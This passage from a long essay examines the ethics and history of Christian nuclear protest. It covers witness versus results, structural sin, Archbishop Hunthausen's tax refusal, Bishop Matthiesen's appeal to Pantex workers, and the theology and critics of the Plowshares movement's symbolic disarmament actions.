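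So a person who calculates consequences may still have reason to protest when success is unlikely. But if retiring the missile would reduce the chance of war by only 1 in a million, the same calculation gives less than five months, and she should not protest. Nor should she if three years of lawful campaigning would do more good, or if the protest is just as likely to make the government keep the missile longer. Nobody knows any of these figures, which is what Yoder meant about steering history.

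A witness instead asks whether the missile is a sin, whether God is calling her to say so in this way, and whether she would wrong anyone by going. Three years in prison matter to her because she may have children or elderly parents, but the 1 in 10,000 chance does not affect her decision.

If a protest has no chance of success, someone who reasons by expected value will stay home rather than lose three years for nothing, unless the protest would do some other good, such as inspiring other people. Someone who protests to bear witness can still go, just as Jeremiah broke his jar without expecting to save the city.

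They also differ when the odds improve, as with an act of sabotage that would kill two guards but have a 1 in 100 chance of getting rid of the missile. By the same arithmetic, it would gain 4,000 years of life, and the guards would lose eighty. To reject it, the reasoner would need some further consideration, such as a public backlash or a rule against killing. Yoder's witness would refuse whatever the odds, because killing the guards is incompatible with the love she is supposed to be showing.

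### Recklessness and self-display

Judging an act by its faithfulness does not mean approving of every sincere act. Merton showed this when he nearly left the Catholic Peace Fellowship over LaPorte's death, only months before he told Forest not to depend on results.

The argument is weaker when other people do harm in response to the protest. If a trespass frightens a young guard into shooting someone, or gives the government an excuse to arrest hundreds of others, Yoder's distinction between the tyrant's fault and ours suggests that the protester is not to blame. Weber would say that a protester who could have foreseen the harm shares the blame. He seems right, and a Christian has her own reason to agree, since she is supposed to love the guard too.

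Self-display is a more persistent danger. Weber called vanity the politician's deadly enemy because it tempts him to care more about the impression he makes than about the consequences of his actions. He suspected that nine out of ten people professing an ethic of conviction were "windbags", intoxicated with romantic sensations. Merton, who had much more sympathy for such people, saw the same temptation in Forest. A campaigner who wants to change a law eventually finds out whether she has failed, but someone who has given up on results has no such check and can go on being arrested for years because it makes her feel important.

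This became an issue for the Plowshares activists, who began hammering on nuclear weapons in 1980. The sociologist Francesca Polletta, praising Nepstad's (2008) study of them, admired their "eager contemplation of arrest and conviction". Merton would have wanted them to examine that eagerness.

### Caring about results and relying on them

The four writers did not always make the same claim. In 1954 Yoder wrote in absolute terms that agape, the self-giving love of the New Testament, "seeks neither effectiveness nor justice", according to *John Howard Yoder’s Political Jesus*. Merton more mildly advised Forest not to *depend* on the hope of results, which left Forest free to want them.

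Yoder moved towards the milder position. Harder quotes lectures Yoder published in 1983, in which he told students that the longer he looked at the question of effectiveness, the less he trusted that way of putting it. In an epilogue he added to *The Politics of Jesus* in 1994, he wrote, "To follow Jesus does not mean renouncing effectiveness." He now said that Jesus shows which kinds of action go with "the grain of the cosmos".

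The milder claim is much easier to defend. A protester can still choose a day when reporters will be there, or drop a tactic that only annoys people, provided she does not make success a condition of acting. But the claim also raises the suspicion that witness is really a long-term strategy. Yoder wrote in 1964 that "in the long run the right way is also the most effective". Merton promised Forest that he would "be able to do more" once he stopped serving causes. Forest adds that a life rooted in following Christ may, ironically, make the work more effective. This idea has some merit, since a movement whose members do not need to win can survive many defeats.

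Yoder was willing to talk about effectiveness to illustrate his hope, but he would not base his hope on it. If he had to prove that nonviolence works before he could trust it, his standard of proof would be his real authority, and that, he said, "would mean another Lord". He would continue to witness even if he became convinced that it would never work, not in a thousand years, whereas a strategist with the same conviction ought to give it up.

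Yoder never thought good would lose in the end. A witness who shares his faith and goes to prison with no chance of changing the policy expects her protest to fail, but she still trusts that God will prevail. Someone without that belief can also decide there are things she must refuse to do, as many secular people have, but she has to accept that her three years in prison may achieve nothing.

The sociologist Sharon Nepstad, interviewed in Religion Dispatches' *Two Wars and No Peace in Sight*, draws a different lesson from religious protest, that peacemaking has to be as strategic as war. She says that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were brilliant strategists whom people now remember as idealised saints, and that most of the valuable lessons come from movements that failed. Someone who follows Merton's milder advice can learn those lessons because he still wants the work to succeed. This is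 much harder for someone who holds Yoder's 1954 claim, because he does not count an unsuccessful protest as a failure.

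## Deterrence as structural sin, and bishops who urged refusal, 1968–1987

A protester who expects no results still has to know what she is protesting and how far she shares in it. When Dorothy Day wrote in 1945 that "we" had killed the people of Hiroshima, she included the universities, but she did not explain how a professor at Notre Dame could share the guilt for a bomb he had never heard of. In 1968 Latin American Catholics began to develop an explanation that theologians call structural sin. They argued that people build wrongdoing into institutions through many personal choices, and that these institutions then draw others into it.

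The Latin Americans were thinking mainly of poverty, but other Catholics made similar arguments about the arms race. In 1981 two American bishops drew practical conclusions from those arguments. One asked workers at a bomb factory to consider resigning, and the other proposed that Americans withhold half of their income tax.

### Whose sin is a structure?

The Latin American bishops set out the idea of structural sin in *Peace* (1968), at their meeting in Medellín, Colombia. They called the region's injustices "a sinful situation". Whole towns lacked necessities and had no say in their own affairs, and the bishops called this "institutionalized violence" even where nobody fired a shot. They mainly blamed rich and powerful people who obstructed change, but they also held responsible anyone who stayed passive "for fear of the sacrifice and personal risk" of acting.

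The bishops were not pacifists. They accepted that an uprising against a long and obvious tyranny could be legitimate, although they expected most revolutions to produce new injustices. They wanted the poor to organise and put pressure on officials. They also condemned the arms race among Latin American countries, which they thought often served a fictitious need, but did not discuss nuclear weapons.

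Gustavo Gutiérrez, a Peruvian priest who had advised the Latin American bishops, developed the argument in *A Theology of Liberation* (1971). He described sin as a social and historical fact, visible in oppressive structures. He traced those structures to a break in people's friendship with God and one another, so a revolution that left selfishness untouched would be incomplete. Brackley's *Social Sin* records that the bishops spoke of "social sin" and "sinful structures" at their next conference, in Puebla, Mexico, in 1979.

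Pope John Paul II (1984) worried that the language of structural sin would excuse individuals from responsibility. In *Reconciliation and Penance*, he insisted that sin in the proper sense is always the act of a free person. He allowed that every sin harms others, and that some sins, such as those against justice, attack a neighbour directly. He also accepted that relations between whole communities can go wrong in ways nobody can trace to particular people, as in the "obstinate confrontation between blocs of nations". But he thought such a confrontation could be called a sin only by analogy, and that blaming "the system" for everything would nearly abolish the idea of personal sin.

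In his view, a sinful situation results from "the accumulation and concentration of many personal sins". He held responsible those who cause or support the evil or profit from it, those who could limit it but fail to out of laziness, fear or indifference, and those who tell themselves that nobody can change the world. A structure does not itself act, so it "cannot in itself be good or bad".

John Paul's position was almost the opposite of William Stringfellow's view that institutions are fallen creatures with a life of their own. Brackley takes a position between them. He agrees that structures do not sin as persons do, but still calls them sinful because they come from sin, offend God and produce death. On Stringfellow's view, replacing every general at the Pentagon might change very little. John Paul's view implies that a protester should start with the generals' consciences, and he warned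 that legal or institutional reforms would not last unless the people responsible had a change of heart.

Three years later, John Paul II (1987) used the stronger phrase himself in *Sollicitudo rei socialis*, writing that "structures of sin" begin with the acts of individuals, who also make them hard to remove. The structures then spread and influence how other people behave. In the arms industry, for example, a senator might vote for a missile to protect jobs in his state. The company that wins the contract lobbies for a successor. An engineer who joins ten years later is still free to object, but because of these earlier choices, objecting would end her career.

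John Paul traced these structures mainly to the desire for profit and the thirst for power, each "at any price". He also wrote that a world divided into ideological blocs "can only be a world subject to structures of sin". This comes close to condemning nuclear deterrence, since each bloc relied on it. But he did not name deterrence, and in 1982 he had told the United Nations that a balanced deterrent "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament. A Catholic who called deterrence a structure of sin therefore went further than the Pope.

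### The arms race and the poor

Other Catholics had condemned the arms race in similar terms without using the phrase. In a 1976 statement to the United Nations, the Holy See argued that weapons kill the poor through their cost even if nobody fires them. The American bishops cited that statement seven years later, and the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Summary The Challenge of Peace* (1983) called the arms race "an act of aggression against the poor" and a folly that did not bring the security it promised.

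Critics questioned how much nuclear spending took from the poor. According to Crisis Magazine's *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age Part II*, the United States spent 6.1 per cent of its national product on defence in 1981, and only about a tenth of that, or 0.6 per cent of the economy, on nuclear arms. This was at least twice what the country gave in foreign aid. The money could have done a great deal for poor people, but Congress might not have spent it on them. The figures also weaken the cost argument as a case against nuclear weapons in particular, because tanks and aircraft carriers cost much more. If a country replaced its bombs with more soldiers, the poor might end up with less.

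In his 1976 essay *It's a Sin to Build a Nuclear Weapon*, Richard McSorley, a Jesuit who taught at Georgetown University, argued that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend it. A man who sets out with a gun to kill his neighbour, and turns back only because police are guarding the house, has already committed murder in his heart. McSorley thought that a country ready to destroy cities in retaliation was in the same position, and that building the weapons was part of the same sin. The American bishops soon disagreed about whether a deterrent threat involves such an intention.

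Part of McSorley's argument was about society as a whole, though he did not use the term "structural sin" for it. He called Americans' readiness to use nuclear weapons the taproot of violence in their country, and doubted that public morality could improve much until they faced that readiness.

### Raymond Hunthausen and the Trident submarines

In the 1970s the Navy began building a base for its new Trident submarines at Bangor, 20 miles west of Seattle. Each submarine would carry 24 missiles with several nuclear warheads apiece. Raymond Hunthausen, who became Archbishop of Seattle in 1975, read McSorley's essay soon after it came out and later said it had prompted him to speak out.

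On 12 June 1981, Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle gave a speech called "Faith and Disarmament" to a regional synod of the Lutheran Church. He said that Hiroshima had challenged his faith "in a way I am only now beginning to understand", according to the National Catholic Reporter, and he called Trident "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound".

Hunthausen became famous for comparing the Trident base to Auschwitz. The comparison fits in some ways, since both places depended on ordinary employees and on neighbours who preferred not to think about what went on there. But the SS built the gas chambers at Auschwitz to kill people, while the Navy maintained that it was building Trident to deter war. Hunthausen rejected this because he regarded Trident as a first-strike weapon, meant for winning a nuclear war. He was partly right. The missiles on the first submarines were not accurate enough to destroy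 most of the Soviet Union's hardened silos, but the Navy was planning a new missile that would be.

Hunthausen's religious argument for unilateral disarmament did not depend on the missile's accuracy. He called disarmament "one obvious meaning of the cross" (quoted in Christian Century, 2018). Jesus had refused to let his disciples defend him with a sword, and Hunthausen thought a nation of Christians should also give up its weapons and accept the risk. When critics called this insane in the face of atheistic communism, he replied that nuclear arms were themselves atheistic. He believed Christians should find their security in God, not in "demonic weapons". The National Catholic Reporter (2018) describes his position as Christian pacifism, which explains why it went well beyond what the Second Vatican Council had taught.

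Hunthausen then proposed that many people refuse to pay half of their federal income tax. Satyagraha Foundation's *Life at Ground Zero of the Nuclear Arms Race* describes this as a call for mass civil disobedience and tax resistance against "nuclear murder and suicide". He preferred to call it obeying God. He compared tax money to the incense that Roman officials had ordered early Christians to burn before the emperor's image, and said Christians should not offer their taxes to a nuclear idol.

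In early 1982 he announced that he would withhold half of his own tax. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reported that this exposed him to a federal indictment, but the government took the money from his salary instead. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Bishop’ Is Outspoken Liberal* (1986) adds that he cooperated with the deductions. He still thought refusing was "an important and valuable witness", and he was still refusing in 1986.

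An interviewer for the Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) noted that Archbishop Hunthausen did not present his convictions about disarmament as moral absolutes of church teaching. A Catholic in Seattle could therefore pay her taxes in full, or even work at the base, without defying her archbishop.

### The Vatican investigation

In 1983 the Vatican sent James Hickey, the Archbishop of Washington, to examine how Hunthausen ran his archdiocese. Seattle Weekly's *The Seattle Archbishop Who Fought for Peace on Earth* calls the public investigation unprecedented. The official complaints included annulments, sterilisations in Catholic hospitals, and a Mass that Hunthausen had allowed a group of gay Catholics to hold in his cathedral, but none concerned Trident. The Vatican then gave an auxiliary bishop, Donald Wuerl, final authority over several of these matters, which caused an uproar when it became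 public in 1986. The Vatican restored Hunthausen's powers in 1987, after a group of American bishops mediated.

Many of Hunthausen's supporters suspected that the real reason for the investigation was his opposition to nuclear weapons, which had made him powerful enemies in Washington. Hickey's record is evidence against the simplest version of this theory. The Catholic Standard's *Archbishop Hickey backs freeze resolution* (March 1982) reported that he supported a mutual and verifiable freeze on nuclear arms, followed by major reductions. But a mutual freeze was much more moderate than unilateral disarmament, and Hickey's opinions are weak evidence of the motives of those who sent him. John Paul II's officials disciplined other clergy over sexual ethics and liturgy, so the stated complaints alone could explain the investigation. Hunthausen's politics may still have made officials in Rome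 more willing to listen to the people who complained.

### Leroy Matthiesen and the workers at Pantex

The warheads for Bangor came by rail from Pantex, a plant outside Amarillo, Texas, where workers did the final assembly of American nuclear weapons. Protesters sometimes sat on the tracks at the Bangor end. The *Clinton St. Quarterly* describes one time when the train waited about ten minutes while officers removed the protesters, then went on into the base.

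Leroy Matthiesen, the Bishop of Amarillo, came from a poor cotton-farming family in West Texas and had worked in the diocese for 35 years, according to the Texas Observer's *Background on the Bishop* (1981). He later said he changed his mind about the bomb in 1981, after Sister Regina Foppe challenged him. Peace Farm, an antinuclear group based near the Pantex plant, quotes his account of praying Psalm 33. At the line "A vain hope for safety is the horse", he found himself saying "the nuclear bomb" instead of "the horse". He also visited a priest jailed for a protest at Pantex. The priest had joined it almost by accident, to take the place of a demonstrator who had to go home.

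In August 1981 the Reagan administration approved the assembly of neutron bombs at Pantex. These release more of their energy as radiation than ordinary nuclear weapons do, so they can kill people with less damage to buildings. On 12 August Pax Christi USA (1981) condemned the decision in a news release and urged bishops and other Catholics to object openly. Matthiesen did so about a week later. In U.S. Catholic he recalled being convinced that Americans had "lost our moral moorings", and noted that the weapon would kill infants in the womb, a point that mattered to Catholics who opposed abortion.

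Matthiesen spent most of his statement arguing against President Reagan's decision, but in one sentence he asked people involved in making and storing the bombs to consider what they were doing, resign, and look for peaceful work. The Texas Observer (1981) put the number of workers at about 2,400. Matthiesen told the magazine that he thought he was the first American bishop to raise the issue, and that in such a patriotic area "this is not a popular stance".

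The first few letters he received supported him, but the local reaction soon turned hostile. With a $10,000 gift from a Catholic religious order, the Oblates of Mary Immaculate, the diocese set up a fund for workers who had quit and were looking for other jobs. The Amarillo branch of the charity United Way then stopped funding the Catholic family service that was offering to counsel them. Only a handful of workers seem to have left because of his appeal.

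That is not surprising, since Pantex paid well and Amarillo had few similar jobs. Many of the workers also believed that their bombs kept the peace. Matthiesen had asked them to risk their livelihoods while risking only his own popularity. The fund was also small for a workforce of that size. The plant could probably have replaced even a hundred workers, but Matthiesen was asking them about their own part in the arms race, and an assembler who resigned would no longer be making bombs.

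### An assembler, a cook and a taxpayer

Catholic moralists judge such cases by a method they call the analysis of cooperation with evil. Formal cooperation means helping a wrongdoer while sharing his purpose, and it is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping without sharing that purpose, and it can be permissible if the help is not wrong in itself and the helper has a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger if the evil is very grave, if the help comes close to the wrongful act, or if the wrongdoer could not easily manage without it.

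A taxi driver who unknowingly takes a robber to a bank has done nothing wrong. But if the passenger explains his plan on the way, the driver would need a very strong reason to keep going, such as having a gun to his head, not just being short of money that month.

To apply the method to Pantex, a Catholic first has to decide what the evil is. Everyone who accepted the Council's teaching agreed that destroying a city would be a crime. If that is the only wrong, the assembler's part in it is remote, because the missile may never be used and other people would have to order and carry out the launch. But if McSorley was right that deterrence is itself a sin, the assembler is contributing to a wrong that is already happening.

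An assembler who wants Soviet cities to burn cooperates formally. Most Pantex workers presumably wanted nothing of the kind, so their cooperation was material. It was still close to the weapon, because they did the last step in making a warhead, which has no peaceful use. On McSorley's view, an assembler would need a very serious reason to stay. Having children to feed is a serious reason, but it weakens if someone offers to support the family while he looks for other work. Matthiesen's fund therefore had a moral purpose as well as a practical one, because it removed part of the justification for staying.

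The cook in the plant's canteen contributes much less directly to the bomb. She makes the same soup she would make in a school, and her leaving would hardly affect the plant's work. Needing a wage is enough reason for her to stay. But if she took the job because she hoped to help destroy Moscow, she would be cooperating formally, and the small size of her contribution would not excuse her.

The taxpayer is even further removed from the weapons, and ordinary Catholic reasoning allows her to pay. Her money goes into a fund that also pays for hospitals and pensions, the law compels her to contribute, and Paul tells Christians in Romans 13 to pay their taxes.

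Hunthausen's refusal is hard to justify as a way of avoiding cooperation. He withheld half his income tax, roughly the share that peace campaigners attributed to the military as a whole. That made sense for a pacifist, but if nuclear weapons took a tenth of military spending, as *Crisis Magazine* reported, someone who objected only to them would have withheld about a twentieth. The government also collected the money anyway, so the Navy lost nothing. Hunthausen just no longer handed it over willingly, much as John Woolman had let officials seize his goods instead of paying.

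His comparison with incense better explains what he did. The early martyrs refused to offer even a pinch of incense, though it would have done little to strengthen the empire, because they thought any offering was an act of worship and they owed worship only to God. If paying for nuclear weapons is idolatry, neither the size of the payment nor its distance from the missile matters. However, the comparison works only if paying the tax expresses trust in the bomb, and someone who pays reluctantly and then writes an angry letter to her senator does not seem to be worshipping it.

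### If everyone is implicated

The more people structural sin implicates, the less clear it is why any one of them should go to prison over it. About 230 million Americans lived under the protection of nuclear weapons in 1981, and most adults helped pay for them. A citizen could accept that she was implicated and still ask why she should break the law when her equally implicated neighbours did not.

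John Paul's correction answers part of this objection. He thought that sharing guilt with others does not reduce a person's own guilt. When ten people beat a man to death, each is guilty of murder. He also thought that people in a sinful situation are guilty to different degrees. A president or the head of an arms company is much guiltier than a canteen cook, and someone who could speak but keeps quiet out of fear is guiltier than someone with no influence. The Latin American bishops had likewise addressed the powerful first and then the passive.

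A person can therefore have a duty to do something about the arms race without having a duty to break the law. The people on John Paul's list could mostly meet their duty by lawful means, such as voting against a missile or speaking out. Matthiesen's request was lawful too, since Pantex workers were free to resign. Refusing to pay tax was illegal, and a citizen who had not yet tried the lawful options could hardly claim that her share in a structural sin required it.

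Tax refusal also raises a problem of fairness. A Catholic who objects to public money for abortions could withhold her share on the same grounds, as could a pacifist who objects to the police. If everyone did this, governments would struggle to pay for anything that some citizens thought gravely wrong. Hunthausen could reply that nothing else in the budget threatened to end human life. That is a strong reason to treat nuclear weapons as an exception, but people who regard abortion as mass killing would make a very similar argument.

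The objection refutes the claim that structural sin by itself obliges people to break the law, but it does not show that nobody should. A person may have further reasons, such as an unusual chance of being heard or a conviction that God is asking this of her. Hunthausen had such a chance because an archbishop's refusal to pay tax made national news, and he lived within sight of the water where the submarines would sail. When he announced his decision in 1982, he told Catholics that each person should decide how to respond, and that he did not expect everyone who agreed with him to refuse to pay tax, because some had families who depended on them.

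## The Plowshares movement and its theology of symbolic disarmament, from 1980

In September 1980, eight Christians used household hammers to damage missile parts in a Pennsylvania factory. The people who followed their example became known as the Plowshares movement. Its founders, the brothers Daniel and Philip Berrigan, had developed the method by damaging draft files during the Vietnam War. Bishop Leroy Matthiesen later asked workers to stop making nuclear weapons, and Bishop Raymond Hunthausen stopped willingly paying for them, but neither suggested that anyone damage one.

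### Draft files in Baltimore and Catonsville

In October 1967 Philip Berrigan, a Josephite priest, and three other men poured blood over about 600 records in a Baltimore draft office. WETA's *The Burning of Paper, Not Children* (2022) quotes their statement that "the pitiful waste of American and Vietnamese blood" began in such offices. At their trial the government disclosed that it kept no duplicates, so destroying a man's file might keep him out of the war.

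On 17 May 1968 Philip Berrigan and his brother Daniel, a Jesuit priest and poet, went with seven other Catholics to the draft office in Catonsville, Maryland. They carried out 378 files of men eligible for service and burned them in the car park with homemade napalm, the jellied fuel that American aircraft were dropping on Vietnam. According to the National Catholic Reporter, they recited the Lord's Prayer over the fire and waited for the police. *The Catonsville 9 and Hard Thoughts on Peace* (Stevens, 2018) quotes the statement Daniel read in court, in which he apologised for "the burning of paper instead of children".

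Other groups soon copied them. Francine du Plessix Gray, who covered one of the trials for The New York Review of Books, counted more than sixty people who had destroyed draft records since 1966 and then waited for arrest. They distinguished this from hit-and-run sabotage because they believed a person who gave up his freedom could move the conscience of the country. The raids also had some practical effect, since draft boards needed months to reconstruct the files and stopped calling men up for a while.

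After the Vietnam War, the Berrigans began protesting against nuclear weapons, where a raid could achieve much less. Burning a draft file might delay one young man's call-up, but the United States had thousands of warheads and could replace any part a protester managed to damage.

### King of Prussia, 9 September 1980

General Electric's plant at King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, made nose cones for a new nuclear warhead, the Mark 12A. In *Swords Into Plowshares*, an essay first published in 1987, Daniel Berrigan (2015) wrote that each warhead had a yield of 335 kilotons and that the Air Force was fitting three to each of 300 missiles. He believed they were accurate enough for a first strike.

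The eight who entered the plant were the Berrigans, the priest Carl Kabat, the nun Anne Montgomery, and four lay people: Molly Rush, John Schuchardt, Elmer Maas and Dean Hammer. Philip had left the priesthood by then. They dented the cones with hammers and poured their own blood from baby bottles over them and over some documents. Then they joined hands, prayed and sang. Two of them had restrained a guard. Tobey (2016) notes in *Plowshares* that some accounts describe a hand on his arm and others a bear hug.

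They said in their statement that they were choosing "God's law of life, rather than a corporate summons to death". They also accused General Electric of draining $3 million a day from the public treasury, "an enormous larceny against the poor". The Holy See had told the United Nations something similar about the arms race in 1976.

By 2016 activists had carried out just over fifty Plowshares actions in the United States, and another group followed the same pattern at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia in 2018.

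### What the hammers and the blood meant

The use of hammers comes from Isaiah 2:4, which Micah 4:3 repeats almost word for word. The prophet foresees a time when nations will "beat their swords into plowshares" and stop learning war. According to Tobey, the eight read this prophecy as a command.

The Plowshares Eight read the swords-into-plowshares verse oddly. In both Isaiah and Micah, the nations beat their own swords into plowshares after God has judged between them. The eight acted without waiting for the nations, and they hammered on nose cones that belonged to someone else. Their action makes more sense as a sign-act like Jeremiah's smashing of the jar, although Jeremiah had bought the jar himself. In a sign-act of this kind, a few people perform on a small scale what God has promised to bring about.

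The activists could argue that the weapons were partly theirs, because the government had built them with their taxes and in their name. Sister Carol Gilbert said something like this after she and two other nuns hammered on a missile silo in Colorado in 2002. Nepstad quotes her in *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* as saying she knew "this little hammer wasn't going to stop the Minuteman missile", but that she could tell God the missile was not in her name.

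Daniel Berrigan explained the blood through Christ's death. Jesus gave his blood for everyone, and Berrigan thought this gift implied a strict taboo against shedding blood again under any circumstances. He concluded that Christians must refuse to kill and also resist those who make or justify nuclear weapons. In his view, a church that blesses war has declared human blood expendable.

Catholics would also associate the blood with the Mass. At the Last Supper, Jesus called the wine his blood of the covenant, recalling how Moses had sealed Israel's promise to obey God by throwing the blood of sacrificed animals over the people. The eight celebrated the Eucharist together the night before they acted. In their statement, they said they drew on their faith in Christ, who had been willing "to suffer rather than to kill". Pouring out their own blood fits that idea.

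The blood also had a purpose that people without religious beliefs can understand. Berrigan described the plant as a campus of anonymous buildings where experts practised "abstract death". Blood on a blueprint suggests what the finished weapon does to a human body, which the blueprint alone does not. This symbolism may not persuade anyone. Berrigan admitted that the symbols appalled some people, and that some of the angriest were Catholics.

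The activists often describe the whole action as a liturgy, though Tobey doubts that most Catholics would recognise it as one. They pray at the site and wait, sometimes for hours, until someone finds them. Tobey told Miller, in *How a Group of Catholic Pacifists Took on the Nuclear State*, that they could often leave unnoticed but never do. The first group turned down an offer to drop all charges because it required them to give up civil disobedience for six months.

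It is less clear how much damage the activists want to do. The University of St Andrews' *The Plowshares Movement* (2023) describes the aim at King of Prussia as partly practical, and Nepstad writes that the nuns in Colorado hoped to disable their silo, although Gilbert's remark about her little hammer suggests otherwise. Tobey thinks the activists need the damage to be both symbolic and real. They want to disable the equipment, but if they destroy too much, the action stops looking nonviolent, and there is no rule for how much is too much. Reading Religion's *Plowshares*, a review of Tobey's book, mentions an activist who repeatedly rammed a security van into a nuclear submarine and counted this as hammering.

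Plowshares activists prefer the term "divine obedience" to "civil disobedience", and Montgomery used it as the title of a 1987 essay. They use the term to restate Peter's answer to the council in Acts 5 and to rebut the charge of lawlessness, since someone who obeys a higher law is not simply doing as she likes. But the term also commits them to a stronger claim than a secular protester makes. The protester has to show that a policy is wrong and that breaking the law is a fair way to oppose it. Someone who speaks of divine obedience is saying that God wants this particular act from her, which a Christian can doubt even while agreeing that the bomb is a sin.

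### Preparing to act

The groups usually prepared over several months in a series of retreats, where they prayed, studied scripture and questioned one another's motives. Anyone could withdraw at any stage. Berrigan writes that each of the eight had to examine their motives, consult loved ones, arrange care for any children and settle duties at work before deciding.

For some of them this was a painful decision. Rush (2020) recalls in *A 40th anniversary Plowshares Eight reflection from Molly Rush* that she went to a retreat to pray and plan when the youngest of her six children were 12 and 15. She worried about leaving her sons, but her fear that a nuclear war would kill them before they grew up led her to act. Another member said during the group's discussions that he or she would go ahead "even if the action went nowhere".

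Jim Forest's experience shows what can go wrong without such preparation. In 1968 he joined the Milwaukee Fourteen, who burned about 10,000 draft files four months after Catonsville. In *The Milwaukee 14*, Forest (2020) recalls that he astonished himself by blurting out "yes" when one of the Catonsville Nine asked whether he was interested. The volunteers, few of whom had met before, spent one weekend at a monastery attending Mass, studying the Bible and discussing their motives. They acted a month later. Forest had a five-year-old son and was in prison for part of the boy's childhood. Half a century later, Forest was still disturbed that it had never occurred to him to back out.

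Over several months, a member of a Plowshares group can have second thoughts, and the others can notice if she is acting out of despair or a wish to be admired. Norman Morrison and Roger LaPorte had nobody in a position to notice this. The other members also have good reason to be frank, because they will all depend on one another during the action and in court.

The process is a weak check on the group's own judgement, as Wilmer Young's meeting in Nebraska was, since most people at a Plowshares retreat come because they already want to act. In his essay, Berrigan recalls that the action went so smoothly that the authorities suspected a leak, and he writes that the group did have an informant, the Holy Spirit, because they had been praying for days. A smooth action is a poor test of a calling, because wrongdoers can be lucky too. People who say they would go ahead even if the action achieved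 nothing should not treat its going smoothly as a sign of God's approval.

Many activists lived in, or close to, communities that shared the risk and its consequences. The best known was Jonah House in Baltimore, which Philip Berrigan and his wife, Elizabeth McAlister, helped to found in 1973. COAT's *A History of Direct Disarmament Actions* describes such houses and the Catholic Worker as the base of the movement, and says they combined soup kitchens and shelters with resistance. Their members reasoned that if a country could ask soldiers to risk their lives in war, people who wanted peace should also be willing to risk something. They also looked after the families of those in prison. With his fund for workers who left Pantex, Matthiesen tried to give the same support to people who had no such community.

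### Why the activists kept going

The sociologist Sharon Nepstad studied why people stayed in the Plowshares movement when it demanded great personal sacrifice and seemed never to win. When her book came out in 2008, about 200 people in several countries had taken part in nearly 80 actions. The typical American participant had received a sentence of one to two years. Nepstad drew mainly on 54 surveys and 35 interviews, according to a review in Times Higher Education.

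Nepstad found that the American branch of the movement lasted even though it faced harsher punishment than most of its counterparts abroad. Most theories of protest would predict that such a movement would fade when the political climate turned against it. She gave much of the credit to the communities, which provided money, friendship and childcare and kept reinforcing the beliefs behind the actions. She also stressed what she calls "legitimacy of means". Before the Berrigans could recruit anyone to damage property, they had to convince devout Catholics that doing so was Christian. They did this by reinterpreting the Bible, presenting Jesus as a man whom the state had executed for his resistance.

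Nepstad's evidence is probably better on those who stayed in the movement than on those who left, since people who leave are harder to find and less likely to fill in a survey about it. But her main finding is convincing. It is very similar to Stanley Hauerwas's earlier theological argument that martyrs need a community that understands what they were faithful to, and she reached it by asking people who had been to prison.

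Kristen Tobey, a scholar of religion, was more interested in what the actions do for the people who carry them out. As an undergraduate she had watched the trial of four activists in Maryland in 2000. The judge would not let the defendants talk about nuclear weapons, they turned their backs on him, and they received much harsher sentences than they had expected. Yet their supporters treated the trial as a celebration. Tobey later studied court transcripts and the activists' own letters, pamphlets and books to find out why.

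Tobey argues that Plowshares actions are performances in two senses. They present something to an audience, as a singer performs an aria, and they bring something about, as a surgeon performs an operation. In her account, activists separate themselves from a warlike state and a complacent church by publicly showing that they stand apart. She borrows the term "boundary work" from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who coined it for the ways scientists separate science from everything else. A conviction confirms the activists' view of themselves as people whom the state persecutes for their witness.

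This explains the mood at the trial and why Tobey avoids calling the Plowshares a movement. She says that movements recruit, which Plowshares activists do not try to do because they regard small numbers as a mark of faithfulness. Other Catholic activists look up to them as an elite, although most Plowshares activists are humble and would not claim the title.

Tobey's reading raises a problem for the activists, though she does not suggest that they are insincere or indifferent to nuclear weapons. If they would welcome acquittal, consider conviction an honour and take public hostility as proof that they are right, then almost no outcome can show them that they have made a mistake, so they must rely heavily on the retreats beforehand to catch one. The review in Reading Religion criticises Tobey for saying too little about influences from outside Catholicism, such as Gandhi, whom Christian pacifists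 of many kinds admired. Readers may come away thinking the Plowshares more isolated than they were.

### The dispute among pacifists

Some of the most serious objections came from people who admired the Berrigans. Thomas Merton died in December 1968 and Dorothy Day in November 1980, eleven weeks after the King of Prussia action, so their doubts concerned the draft raids. Most of those doubts also apply to the Plowshares.

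Day at first defended Catonsville. Forest heard her tell a Catholic conference in 1968 that it was nonviolent, because the nine had attacked only symbols of enslavement, as Jesus had when he overturned the tables in the Temple. By December 1970 she had drawn back. She explained in *Dan Berrigan in Rochester* that the Catholic Worker did not take part in such actions because right-wing groups had wrecked its own members' mailing lists and records and burned their houses and barns. She cited the golden rule, and in the same article she sent the imprisoned Berrigans her love and prayers. *A Catholic Worker discussion on property destruction and nonviolence* (Cornell, 2018) uses her remark "These acts are not ours" to sum up her position.

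The Berrigans replied that some property has no right to exist. Forest argued the same in the declaration he drafted for the Milwaukee Fourteen, which says that "property is not sacred" and gives the gas ovens in Germany as an example. Few people would blame a prisoner who wrecked a gas oven, but the vandals who destroyed the Catholic Worker's mailing lists presumably thought those lists served an evil cause too. The Berrigans therefore needed a way to distinguish the ovens from the lists. Brendan Walsh, who helped with the Catonsville raid, suggested one to the Baltimore Sun (2008). He agreed that people cannot go around destroying everything they hate, but thought it might be acceptable to destroy something whose only purpose is to get people killed.

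Walsh's test protects the mailing lists and is much stricter than Forest's declaration, which also mentions slum housing, where people live. A nose cone for a hydrogen bomb seems to fail the test more clearly than anything in a draft office. But a defender of deterrence would say that the cone's purpose is to prevent a war, so the test works only for those who have already rejected deterrence. Stephen Sachs, who prosecuted the Catonsville Nine, objected to letting protesters decide such questions at all. He granted that they were sincere and even brave, but he called it "an intolerable position" in a democracy for people to take the law into their own hands. Plowshares activists partly address his objection by staying to face a jury, but only after they have damaged the cone.

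The effect on people who happened to be in the room is harder to defend. At Catonsville the nine grappled with the clerks, and one clerk needed treatment for minor injuries, according to HuffPost. In Milwaukee, Forest took hold of a terrified cleaning woman named Pauline Gaydos and walked her backwards into an office, where he calmed her down. "Thank God she didn't have a heart attack," he wrote later. The guard at King of Prussia had not agreed to take part in a liturgy either. Someone who believes that all human life is sacred has to count these people's fear as a real harm, even if it is tiny compared with a nuclear war.

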